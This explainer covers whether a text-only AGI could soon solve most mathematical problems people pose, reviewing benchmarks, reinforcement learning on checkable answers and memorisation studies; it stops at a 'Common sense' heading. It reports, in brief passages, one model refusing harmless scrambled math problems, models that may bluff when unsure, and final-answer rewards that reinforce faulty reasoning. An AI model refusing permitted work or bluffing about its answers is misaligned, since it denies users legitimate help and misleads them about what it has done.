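# Could a verbal-only AGI soon solve most of the mathematical problems that people pose?

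## What the claim says

The claim is a forecast that a verbal-only AGI will, within a few years, solve most of the mathematical problems that people pose to one another. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. A verbal-only AGI works only through text, with no body and no need to see pictures. The problems are the kind found in competition papers and textbooks, short enough to state in half a page.

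In the early 2020s, such predictions were speculation. As of December 2026, parts of the claim can be checked, because text-based systems have scores on mathematics competitions and have helped settle problems that had been open for decades. Other parts are still in dispute, partly because some of the evidence is only weeks old and partly because the claim is vague about which problems count. People can reach opposite verdicts from the same results depending on whether they count homework questions or unsolved conjectures.

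### Text in, text out

The claim is about language models. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a language model as a machine that predicts the next token. A token is a word or a piece of one ("un", "believ" and "able" are three tokens), and the list of possible tokens is fixed before training. The model is a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token on the list. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, its parameters, to improve the predictions. To produce text, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and applies the function again. The model produces everything this way, from the sum of two fractions to a ten-page proof. Current models usually produce a long stretch of working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before the answer.

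"Verbal-only" could describe three set-ups, since in each the model reads and writes only text. In the first, the model has only the problem and its own working. In the second, surrounding software (which Liu calls a "harness") runs code that the model writes and pastes the result back into the text. In the third, the harness passes the model's proof to Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step, and returns any error messages. Running code and checking proofs can help the model, so a result means little unless one knows which set-up produced it.

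The word also sets no limit on effort. Danus, a system that Liu helped build, runs many copies of a model as a kind of research group, and it needed about five days for one problem in combinatorics.

The restriction to text excludes fewer problems with pictures than one might expect. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high school competitions, including geometry problems, in which diagrams can be written as text in a drawing language called Asymptote. Someone has to transcribe the diagrams, though, and in some areas of mathematics that may not be enough. Liu singles out low-dimensional topology and symplectic geometry, where visualization is essential and some arguments are hard to put into rigorous words.

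"AGI" is harder to define. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives a common short definition, AI that can match human abilities at most tasks. Daniel Reeves, who runs a forecasting question on AI and mathematics, uses a stricter one, a system that could automate essentially all the work people can do over the internet. On either definition, a machine that does superb mathematics and nothing else is not an AGI. A strict definition also makes part of the forecast true by definition, since a machine that matches people at nearly all intellectual work can do textbook exercises, leaving only the date to predict. The more interesting possibility is that a machine could solve most of the mathematical problems people pose without being an AGI.

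"Human-posed" means that a person asked the question, rather than a machine picking it at random from all possible statements. This restriction makes the forecast easier to fulfil, because examiners set questions they can answer themselves and researchers mostly ask questions they have some hope of answering. "Near term" means within about five years of the forecast, so the deadline for a 2021 forecast has passed and the deadline for a 2025 forecast is 2030.

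### Two neighbouring formulations

The idea of "verbal parity" is close to what the claim means by a verbal-only AGI. In its first form, a machine has verbal parity if it can respond to any written input as well as a human could. This definition fails because only one person can answer some questions, such as "What is in your pocket?" A more precise form requires the machine to do any task presented in English better than 95% of English speakers.

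This is an odd bar for mathematics. Well over 95% of English speakers cannot solve an olympiad problem, so a little partial progress on the hardest questions would be enough to meet it. The bar is difficult only because it is so broad. "Whatever task" includes legal letters and comic verse as well as algebra, so a machine could solve every problem in every mathematics textbook and still lack verbal parity.

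Reeves's question is narrower, but its problems are much harder. He posted it on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, under the title *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* For the answer to be yes, an AI must be able to solve any mathematical problem that fits on a sheet of paper and that a team of Fields medallists can solve. (The Fields Medal is among the highest honours in mathematics.) If AGI by his definition arrives first, the question is void. After the summer of 2025, traders put the chance of a yes at about one in five.

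Reeves's conditions answer objections that any version of the claim faces. The problem must fit on one readable sheet, though it may cite any peer-reviewed paper as background, and Reeves suspects that every interesting problem fits on a page anyway. A failure counts against the AI only if it came from a lack of mathematical brilliance, not from trick wording. The AI must also be cheaper and faster than the best humans. It does not need taste, the researcher's sense of which questions deserve the effort, because the claim is only about answering questions that people pose.

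One trader questioned that last point. He thought it would be stupid to resolve the question as "yes" if an AI could fill 300 papers in a leading journal with counterexamples to other people's conjectures but still not make mathematicians obsolete. Reeves replied that making mathematicians obsolete was never a requirement. If an AI solves a famous problem and then fails on easy ones, his test is whether a human with the same abilities would rank as the greatest mathematical problem solver of all time, which he acknowledges is a judgement call.

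Reeves has since also set a much lower bar. In *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, he asks for a problem that he can solve but none of the leading models can.

All these formulations use "any" where the forecast has "most", so the forecast allows more failures. But it is more demanding in scope than Reeves's Manifold question, which covers only problems that people can solve, because it covers the problems that people pose, including every open question in mathematics.

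### Four classes of half-page problem

An exercise asks the solver to apply what a course has covered. *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* opens with an exercise about coins. George has seven pennies, a dime and three quarters, or 92 cents, and Harriet has four pennies and four quarters. George pays Harriet 31 cents in exact change, and she then gives him half of her pennies. The solver has to work out how much George has left. George can make 31 cents only with a quarter and six pennies, so Harriet then has ten pennies and gives him five, which leaves him with 66 cents. The arithmetic is trivial, but the solver has to know what the coins are worth and notice that "exact change" determines which coins George gives.

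An olympiad problem requires little beyond school mathematics, but solving it takes an idea. A well-known example comes from the 1988 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best school students. The task is to prove that if a and b are positive whole numbers and ab + 1 divides a² + b², then the quotient is a perfect square. With a = 2 and b = 8, the quotient is 68 / 17 = 4. The mathematician Daniel Litt observes in Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that the best students have about an hour and a half for each problem, which puts some limit on the difficulty. Liu adds that the syllabus is fixed, a solution is guaranteed to exist, and there is a large archive of past problems to train on.

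A research lemma, a step that a mathematician needs on the way to something larger, comes with none of those assurances. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten such lemmas under the name First Proof. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* explains that they drew the questions from their own forthcoming papers. Liu reports on a question at this level, whether the coefficients of the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial of a matroid always rise to a peak and then fall. A matroid is an abstract structure that captures what it means for vectors to be independent. According to Liu, the answer is no. The question fits on one line only because it relies on definitions that would take pages, so under a half-page limit, problems must be allowed to assume standard definitions.

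A famous open problem, such as the Collatz conjecture, is one that many people have tried to solve but nobody has. The conjecture is about sequences that can start with any positive whole number. If a number is even, the next number is half of it; if it is odd, the next is three times it plus one. Starting from 5, the sequence continues 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematical questions, still listed the full conjecture as open in the autumn of 2026.

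The borders between these classes are not firm. A public list numbers the hundreds of questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Problem 397 was listed as open until, as Liu recounts, it turned out to be from the 2012 test that selects China's olympiad team. A problem's class therefore depends on what people know about it at the time and cannot be determined from its wording.

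Some researchers prefer to rank problems by the time a skilled person needs to solve them. Alexander Wei of OpenAI did so in an interview with Scientific American, going from fifth-grade homework, at a second or two per question, up through the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a fifteen-question contest. Litt considers time a poor measure of difficulty. It certainly fails for the hardest problems, which nobody has ever solved.

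The standard for solving a problem also differs between classes. The coin exercise ends in a number, so an examiner can look at "66" and ignore the rest. This final-answer grading suits the MATH collection, where each problem has a worked solution and a separate final answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) describes how a checker can compare that answer with the model's, allowing for equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5. A program can grade thousands of answers an hour this way, but it also gives full marks to a lucky guess or to two errors that cancel.

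The olympiad problem above asks for a proof, so there is no final answer to compare. The examiner has to read every step of the argument, which is called proof grading. Most research questions need it too. For example, "yes" has a decent chance of being the right answer to the Collatz conjecture, but it is useless without a proof. Lean can check the steps in place of the examiner, provided that someone has translated the statement faithfully into its language. A headline figure for the share of problems a model solved may come from either kind of grading, and the two are not interchangeable.

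### Why "all" fails and "most" is ambiguous

A problem that fits within the half-page limit can still have a very long solution. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) states the hypothesis in one sentence: certain points at which a function called zeta equals zero all lie on one line in the complex plane. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. The first proof, which the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified as correct in November 2026, is 17 million lines of Lean, though shorter proofs may follow.

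No algorithm can tell, for every Diophantine equation, whether it has a solution. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients for which one wants whole-number solutions. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has solutions, such as x = 3 and y = 2, while x² + y² = 3 has none. David Hilbert asked for such an algorithm in 1900, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that none exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. The proof shows how to turn any computer program into a Diophantine equation that has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops. An algorithm for the equations could therefore also tell, for every program, whether it stops, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible.

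The theorem also rules out any general rule that computes an upper limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof from the length of the statement. With such a rule, a computer could decide the equations by checking every possible proof up to that limit.

An AI that runs on a computer is an algorithm, so no AI will correctly answer every question of the form "does this equation have a solution?" Strictly, this doesn't rule out an AI that answers every such question that fits on half a page. There are only finitely many of those, and a correct table of answers to a finite list exists in principle, even if nobody can compile it. But some problems that people have posed in less than half a page can't be settled from the usual axioms. The continuum hypothesis, which takes one line to state, says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers.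 Liu cites it as a statement that ZFC, the standard list of axioms for mathematics, leaves undecided. One may accept "undecidable" as a solution, but neither a machine nor a person can derive a yes or a no from those axioms.

"Most" refers to a proportion, so the claim depends on which problems are counted. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to have their AI agents work on unsolved problems, lists 57,410 of them by its own count. If these were combined with the 12,500 competition problems in MATH, a system that solved every competition problem and no unsolved one would score about 18%, compared with 100% on MATH alone.

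Some open problems in such catalogues are as short and familiar as the exercises. *Open problems*, a list on the site Conjectures.io, includes the question of whether every odd number above 1 is the sum of a power of 2 and a number not divisible by any square larger than 1. A teenager can understand it and test it on small cases. The proportion of problems solved also depends on how repeated questions are counted. If a question counts each time somebody asks it, homework far outnumbers everything else. If each distinct statement counts once, anyone with a supply of conjectures can lower the proportion by posing them.

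## The case for early success: the abilities needed and how models acquire them

Optimists argue that mathematics suits a text-only machine better than almost any other skilled work. Mathematicians write down what they know, whereas much of a surgeon's knowledge is manual skill. Programs can check many of the answers, so a machine's mistakes can be caught without waiting for an experiment. Textbooks, exams and contests supply plenty of practice problems. A machine trained on most of what people have written about a subject, and graded on millions of attempts at its problems, should become good at it. The most optimistic add that this requires only larger models and small refinements, not new ideas.

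Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022), in *Minerva*, describe a common belief at the time that machines would need new designs, outside tools such as a Python interpreter, or "a more profound paradigm shift" to solve quantitative problems. The optimists, who disagreed, have turned out to be mostly right about the method for exercises. Their argument is less secure for research, where most questions require grading a proof and open problems have no answer key.

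### What a solver needs

A solver has to read the problem correctly, recall the relevant facts, choose an approach, carry out a long calculation without error, and notice when something has gone wrong. People learn these abilities together, but language models acquired them through different methods over several years.

The errors of Minerva, a Google language model from 2022, give a rough idea of which abilities early models most lacked. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues examined 201 problems that a larger version of Minerva solved and a smaller one did not. The smaller model reasoned incorrectly in 82 cases and miscalculated in 70. It misunderstood the question in only 22, relied on a false fact in 16 and invented a mathematical object in 4. So even the smaller model could usually understand the question and recall the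 relevant mathematics, and most of its failures were in reasoning or calculation. But the sample includes only problems that the larger model could solve. On olympiad problems, choosing an approach is presumably a bigger obstacle.

### Reading and recall from technical text

Google made Minerva by further training PaLM, a general-purpose language model, on 38.5 billion tokens of technical material, split about evenly between scientific preprints and web pages with mathematical notation. The task was still to predict the next token, which can teach a model some mathematics because predicting it correctly often requires mathematics. For example, to predict what follows "the slope of the line y = 4x + 6 is", a model needs some way of picking out the 4.

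How the text was prepared also mattered. Standard cleaning software often strips out the symbols that make up a formula, but Google kept the formulas intact.

The table shows how the extra training affected the largest version, which has 540 billion parameters. MATH is the collection of competition problems from the previous section. The undergraduate set has 272 problems from MIT courses on subjects such as differential equations and special relativity. GSM8K consists of word problems that a talented middle school student should be able to solve.

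| Model | MATH | Undergraduate science | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, one attempt | 8.8% | 7.1% | 56.5% |
| Minerva, one attempt | 33.6% | 17.6% | 58.8% |
| Minerva, majority vote | 50.3% | 30.8% | 78.5% |

Training on technical text almost quadrupled the MATH score but barely improved results on the word problems, which need only simple arithmetic and careful reading. It also mattered more than model size, since the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1% on MATH, beating a version of PaLM more than sixty times as large. This supports the optimists' claim that models can learn the knowledge they need from text.

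However, there is less text to learn from near the research frontier. Thousands of web pages explain how to complete the square, while a specialised topic in arithmetic geometry may have only a handful of papers. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) says that models understand advanced subjects only superficially because of this scarcity.

### Writing out the working

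Minerva's users gave it four problems with worked solutions before posing a new one. The model continued the pattern, writing out a solution to the new problem before giving its answer. This was an early form of chain of thought, which later models produce without examples to copy.

Writing the steps helps because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and all the work must fit into that computation if the answer has to come at once. The model can instead write out intermediate results and use them later, as a person does when multiplying on paper. One MATH problem is to find where a line parallel to y = 4x + 6 crosses the y-axis if it passes through (5, 10). Minerva solved it in easy steps, each following from the one before. It wrote that the slope must be 4, put the point into the equation to get y − 10 = 4(x − 5), simplified this to y = 4x − 10, and set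 x to zero to get −10.

But errors accumulate. If each step is right 95% of the time and a solution takes twenty steps, the whole solution is right only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure rises to 82%. Minerva, which had no calculator, was far less reliable than that on large numbers. It got over 80% of ten-digit additions right but only a little over 20% of eighteen-digit ones.

### Many attempts and a vote

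A language model draws its tokens at random, so a second attempt at the same problem usually differs from the first. Minerva therefore attempted each problem many times and returned the most common final answer. On MATH, 64 attempts per problem raised the largest model's score from 33.6% to 50.3%, a level that forecasters had not expected until 2025. On the undergraduate set, the same method raised its score to 30.8%.

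Voting among repeated attempts works when the errors are spread over different wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem with probability 0.4 on each attempt, and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1. A single attempt fails 60% of the time. But in 64 attempts, the right answer gets about 26 votes on average and each wrong answer about 6, so the right answer wins more than 99.9% of the time.

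Now suppose the right answer still has probability 0.4, but one wrong answer has 0.5, perhaps because the problem contains a trap. With 64 attempts, the wrong answer gets about 32 votes on average and the right one about 26. The right answer wins less than one time in five, so voting does worse than a single attempt. With 1,000 attempts, the right answer almost never wins. More attempts make voting more likely to select the model's most probable answer, even when that answer is a systematic mistake.

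This also explains why the benefit levels off. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 attempts at each MATH problem gave 97% of the accuracy of much larger numbers. By then the most common answer is usually clear, and more votes will not change it.

Another measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, regardless of which answer wins the vote. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would therefore have about a 92% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, since 1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 0.92.

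A correct attempt is useful only if someone can identify it. On average, two or three of the 256 attempts are right, and a vote will discard them if any wrong answer is more common. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva solved 27.6% of MATH problems at the first attempt and 43.4% by vote, but for 84.5% of the problems at least one of its 256 attempts ended in the right answer. The researchers had checked only the final answers, and some of the correct ones came from faulty reasoning. After reading the working in a sample of cases and discounting those with faulty reasoning, they still estimated that the figure was above 68%. For roughly a quarter of the problems, then, the model had written a sound solution that the vote did not select.

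Much of the progress since 2022 has come from closing this gap. One way is to change the model so that its attempts are usually right rather than rarely right. Another is to get better at recognising which attempts are right.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it. In mathematics, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem whose answer is already known. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if not. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely.

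The most common version of this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A right attempt scores higher on problems the model finds harder. But if all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

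The method suits mathematics because a program can check the answers. Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots relied on people's judgements of which response was better, which are slow and expensive to collect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites automatic checking as one reason the method became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. In March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) called the method the dominant way to train such models after they have learned from text.

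Reinforcement learning also seems to improve how models choose an approach and check their work, the abilities they learned least well from text alone. No one tells the model to try another method when it is stuck or to test an answer on a small case. But if attempts that do these things reach the right answer more often, the reward makes these habits more common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these behaviours as arising spontaneously from the training. That may overstate the training's role, because models sometimes recheck their work before any reinforcement learning.

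Like all final-answer grading, the reward ignores the reasoning. Among the hardest MATH problems that Minerva answered correctly, about 30% of the solutions had incomplete or incorrect reasoning. Rewarding final answers would reinforce that reasoning along with the sound reasoning. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on automatic checks a bottleneck in fields where the truth is ambiguous. Most mathematical statements are not ambiguous, but checking a long proof can take as much work as settling an ambiguous question.

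### Does the training teach anything new?

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, raised a more basic objection in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They argued that reinforcement learning only brings out what the base model could already do before this training. If so, practice on checkable problems would make a model more reliable without enabling it to solve problems that were previously beyond it, and the optimists could not count on such practice to get models from exercises to research.

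Their test used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. A model that had learned to solve new problems should have stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts both were given. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the one-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 went down.

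The likely explanation is that training concentrates the model on methods that already work. If a model often solves a problem by one method and rarely by another, the reward strengthens the common method, and the rare one may disappear. Losing the rare method does no harm on that problem, but that method might have been the only one that worked on another problem.

Guessing explains some of the base models' results but not most of them. Answers on one benchmark, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the models' reasoning. For 24 of the 25 GSM8K questions that a base model had solved only rarely, they found at least one sound solution. Among the hardest AIME problems, they found one for five out of six, excluding one unclear case.

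They also found that training a model on solutions written by a stronger model, which is called distillation, widens the range of problems it can solve. A model trained this way beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. They limit their conclusion to the reinforcement learning methods of the time and suggest that longer training or better exploration might do more.

In a reply the same year, *ProRL* (2025) reported that longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve. Other replies that year argued that reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills they previously had only separately.

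Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, show how combining skills could produce a new ability. Suppose a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7^5, or about 17%. The model now sometimes solves a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new step.

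To test this, they created exercises in four algebraic systems, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube, and disguised them so that they could not have appeared in the models' training text. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. The success rate on chains correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse because the training rewards average performance rather than each skill separately.

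The two groups disagree partly about what counts as being able to solve a problem. Wang and colleagues count a model as incapable if it fails in about 128 attempts. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would fail that test 73% of the time. Given 1,024 attempts, the same model has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and Yue's group would then say that it could solve the problem all along. For longer solutions, the distinction loses its practical meaning. If a base model has a 30% chance of getting each step right, it produces a correct twenty-step solution about once in 29 billion attempts, which is too rare for anyone to observe even if the model counts as able to solve the problem.

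Yue's objection is stronger when the model lacks a necessary step altogether, because sharpening the steps it already has does not help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trace the difficulty to groups in which every attempt fails. Every score in such a group is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems it has most to learn from. To address this, they find problems at the edge of the model's ability, show it a teacher's solutions to about twenty of them, and then return to reinforcement learning. They repeat this three times.

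Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, much as Yue's group would have predicted. The version with a teacher raised it by 9.8 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, while 38 cases that the base models had solved were lost. These results call for caution because the score counts final answers and so includes some lucky guesses. The starting scores were also strangely low. A model with DeepSeek-R1 in its name solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt, so the set-up may have been holding the models back.

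Even taken at face value, the result is at best a partial refutation, because the new ideas came from the teacher. It does suggest that a stuck model needs very little outside help to make progress. That is encouraging for problems somebody has already solved, since a teacher can be found for those. For open problems, a model would have to take the teacher's place by occasionally finding a solution itself and recognising it.

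The dispute matters to the forecast mainly for research problems. Base models can already solve most exercises within a few hundred attempts, as Minerva's pass@256 showed in 2022, so a student with homework needs training only to make those rare successes routine. Training still had room to do this in 2025. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning methods, and each left the trained model's one-attempt score more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. None of these experiments involved the largest commercial models, so they don't show how far the most expensive training extends the range of problems a model can solve.

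### Longer reasoning

Minerva wrote at most 512 tokens per answer, or roughly a page. Three years later, Yue's group let even small models write up to 16,384. A longer chain of thought gives a model room to try an approach, abandon it and start again, and reinforcement learning encourages this behavior. Gemini Deep Think, Google's system for hard reasoning problems, also explores several lines of thought in parallel. Researchers use the term "test-time compute" for all computation used while answering, whether it goes into longer reasoning, more attempts or more copies of the model.

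Feng and colleagues measured how more computation affected Deep Think's score on 30 olympiad-style proof problems, with human experts marking the proofs. Deep Think had no tools and one try per problem at each amount of computation. Its score rose substantially as they increased the computation by factors of ten and more, and eventually levelled off. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) reports a best score of about 90% for the January 2026 version. That version needed about a hundredth of the computation to match the July 2025 version, which had reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

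So in early 2026, models were still improving both by thinking for longer and by getting more out of the same amount of thinking. On a harder, internal set of exercises at the level of a doctoral student, Deep Think's score also rose with computation, but only to about 38%. The mathematicians who read its output found that mistakes and invented facts made Deep Think unreliable on longer arguments. Feng's team concluded that longer reasoning would not be enough for research.

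### Writing, criticising and revising

Aletheia, a system built on Deep Think, separates writing a proof from judging it. A Generator writes a candidate solution, and a Verifier checks it. If the Verifier finds the solution correct, Aletheia returns it. If the solution needs small repairs, a Reviser makes them and the Verifier checks the new version. If the flaw is critical, the Generator starts again. If the system reaches a preset limit before the Verifier approves a solution, it reports no solution. All three parts are Gemini models with different instructions, and they work in ordinary mathematical prose, without Lean.

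Feng and colleagues observed that a model often finds errors it missed while writing a solution once it sees the finished solution without the long chain of thought that led there. They offer two possible reasons. Training may have encouraged the model to bluff when it is unsure, or the pages of text leading up to a conclusion may misleadingly make it look more probable to the model.

Aletheia scored 93% on the 30 olympiad-style problems, slightly above Deep Think's best score, and used less computation. It returned solutions to 29 of them, and its accuracy on those was 96%. It used no tools on this test, so the result is strictly text-only. The approach also works with models from outside Google. In 2025 Huang and Yang built a similar loop of solver and verifier around three companies' models, and each reached gold-medal level on that year's olympiad problems.

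Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the doctoral exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were right. An ordinary model tends to answer every question, so the user has to check all of its answers. Because Aletheia left the other exercises unanswered, an expert has considerably less to read.

For research, Aletheia also searches the web. Without search, the model supported a claim about knots by citing a theorem from a paper that does not exist. After training with search, it mostly cited real papers, but sometimes for results they do not contain. Letting it run Python code hardly reduced its calculation errors. Feng's team infer that the model was already good at such calculations. That would be a large improvement on Minerva, which had trouble with eighteen-digit sums, and would support the text-only forecast.

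Open problems are much harder for the Verifier. In December 2025, Google ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems then marked as open on the public list. It returned 212 answers, and mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed, although the Verifier had approved them all.

A fairly good checker can produce such a poor result when right answers are rare. If all of Aletheia's solutions to the 488 problems for which it returned nothing were wrong, the Verifier stopped about 78% of the wrong solutions. That is a respectable rate for an exam on which most solutions are right. But when there are hundreds of wrong solutions and only a few right ones, the 22% of wrong solutions that pass outnumber the right ones. Pass@k has the same problem, because more attempts produce more right answers but also more wrong ones that look right.

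Better models get a larger share of their solutions right. In February 2026, Aletheia made two runs on the ten First Proof lemmas with newer versions of Gemini. Each run returned six solutions, and by the majority view of the experts consulted, four were right in one run and five in the other. However, mathematicians had already proved these lemmas, so right answers were probably more common than for Erdős's open questions.

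The remaining 63 answers to the Erdős problems were technically correct, but 50 of them misinterpreted what Erdős was asking. When the wording was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to solve the easiest interpretation, even when an expert would have seen immediately that it was not the intended one. The Verifier did little to prevent this, presumably because it is the same kind of model and works from the same wording.

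## The case against: memorisation, common sense and unreliable reasoning

Sceptics argue that test scores exaggerate what language models can do. They say that models have memorised many of the test problems, and that problems about everyday situations require knowledge of the world that text does not provide. They also say that models cannot tell when a problem is false or has no answer, and that a machine working only in text is bad at problems involving space or diagrams. If all of this were true, a model could do very well on published tests and still fail on most of the problems that people pose.

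All four premises were reasonable in 2023. By late 2026 the premise about common sense has lost most of its support, at least for school problems, and the one about false statements remains the best supported.

### Memorised problems

MATH and GSM8K have been public since 2021, so the training data of a model trained on web pages since then probably includes some of their problems, which researchers call contamination. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores for four small open models, based on signs that a model has memorised a test's wording. Falcon3-3B-Instruct had the highest contamination scores, 70.8% on MATH and 78.1% on GSM8K. Pythia-1.4B, the comparison model, scored about 15% on MATH and 1% on GSM8K.

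Every model scored zero for memory of particular wording on a slightly reworded version of GSM8K. A model could score zero on a reworded problem even if it solved the problem easily.

A model that has seen a problem before may still be able to solve it without relying on memory, so researchers alter the problem and check how the answer changes. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains the logic. If a small edit changes the question's meaning, a model that reasons should change its answer, while one that relies on memory may repeat the old one. If the edit changes only the wording, a model that reasons should give the same answer, while one that relies on memory may no longer find it. In the exercise about George and Harriet's coins, the answer was 66 cents. If Harriet gives back all her pennies instead of half, George ends up with 71 cents, and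 a model that still answers 66 is probably relying on memory.

GSM-Symbolic (2024) applied this idea to grade-school problems by turning them into templates in which a program can change the numbers. Functional-MATH did the same for the MATH benchmark. MATH-Perturb (2025) reported that several leading models scored lower on the altered version, which suggests that their scores depended on familiarity with the original numbers.

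New numbers don't change the method, though, and a model can memorise a method too. *MATH-Perturb* therefore alters problems in two ways, starting from the hardest level of MATH, according to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025). A simple alteration leaves the original method intact. A hard one changes about as few words, but the original method no longer works. An easier example than those in the set is to find the smallest value of x² − 6x + 10. Completing the square gives (x − 3)² + 1, so the answer is 1. Changing the 6 to an 8 is a simple alteration, because the same steps work. Adding "where x is at least 5" is a hard one, because a model that completes the square and reads off the last number will still give 1, but the correct answer is now 5.

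A lower score on the hard kind is difficult to interpret because the new problems are also harder, so even a student who had memorised nothing would lose marks on them.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseMath*, tried to get around this by reversing problems. They hid one of the numbers in a problem, supplied the original answer as a fact, and asked for the hidden number. For example, "A train travels at 60 km/h for three hours; how far does it go?" becomes "A train travels 180 km in three hours; how fast is it going?" The new answer is already known because it is the number they hid. They compared 20 open models on the original and reversed versions of six sets of problems, with ten attempts at each problem.

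On GSM8K, 15 of the 20 models did worse on the reversed problems. The large losses were mostly among weaker models. Mixtral-8x7B fell from 57.4% to 42.9% and Llama3.1-8B from 52.1% to 41.4%. None of the eight models that scored above 90% on the original problems lost more than about four points. So memory of particular problems explains little of the stronger models' success at school arithmetic.

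Reversing AIME problems lowered some models' scores and raised others'. The 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 56.8% to 37.5% on the 2024 problems, but Gemma3-12B rose from 14.3% to 46.4% on those from 2025. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gains partly to low starting scores and small sets of problems. Another likely reason is that the hidden number is often small and easy to find by trial, whereas the original answer can be as large as 999. Reversal clearly changes the difficulty too, so the gains and losses don't measure memorisation alone.

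The individual mistakes are more informative. Models sometimes gave the answer to the original problem, which looks like memorisation, but that number also appears in the reversed problem, so they could have copied it from there. Models from the same family tended to fail on the same reversed problems. If difficulty were the only cause, models from different families should have failed on the same ones too. Shared training data is one plausible explanation.

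None of these 20 models was among the strongest commercial systems. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) included three that were: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They scrambled the text of AIME problems in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backwards or interleaving the letters of two problems, without changing the mathematics. They told the model how to undo a transformation if it needed explaining. A patient person could recover every problem by hand.

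GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to trick it. Two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost about half their accuracy, and open models scored zero on some transformations.

This is good evidence that the best models don't depend on familiar-looking text. It is weaker evidence against memorisation, because the answers stayed the same. A model that unscrambled a 2024 problem could still have memorised the solution, and both contests had been public for some time. But memorisation cannot explain a correct solution to a problem that nobody had solved before.

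Golikov and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to contamination. They asked models to solve several unrelated problems one after another in a single response and marked only the last. All five open models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, while the commercial models held up better. In some of the open models, the middle and late layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier, irrelevant problems. So for these models, earlier working in a long chain of thought interferes with later working.

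### Common sense

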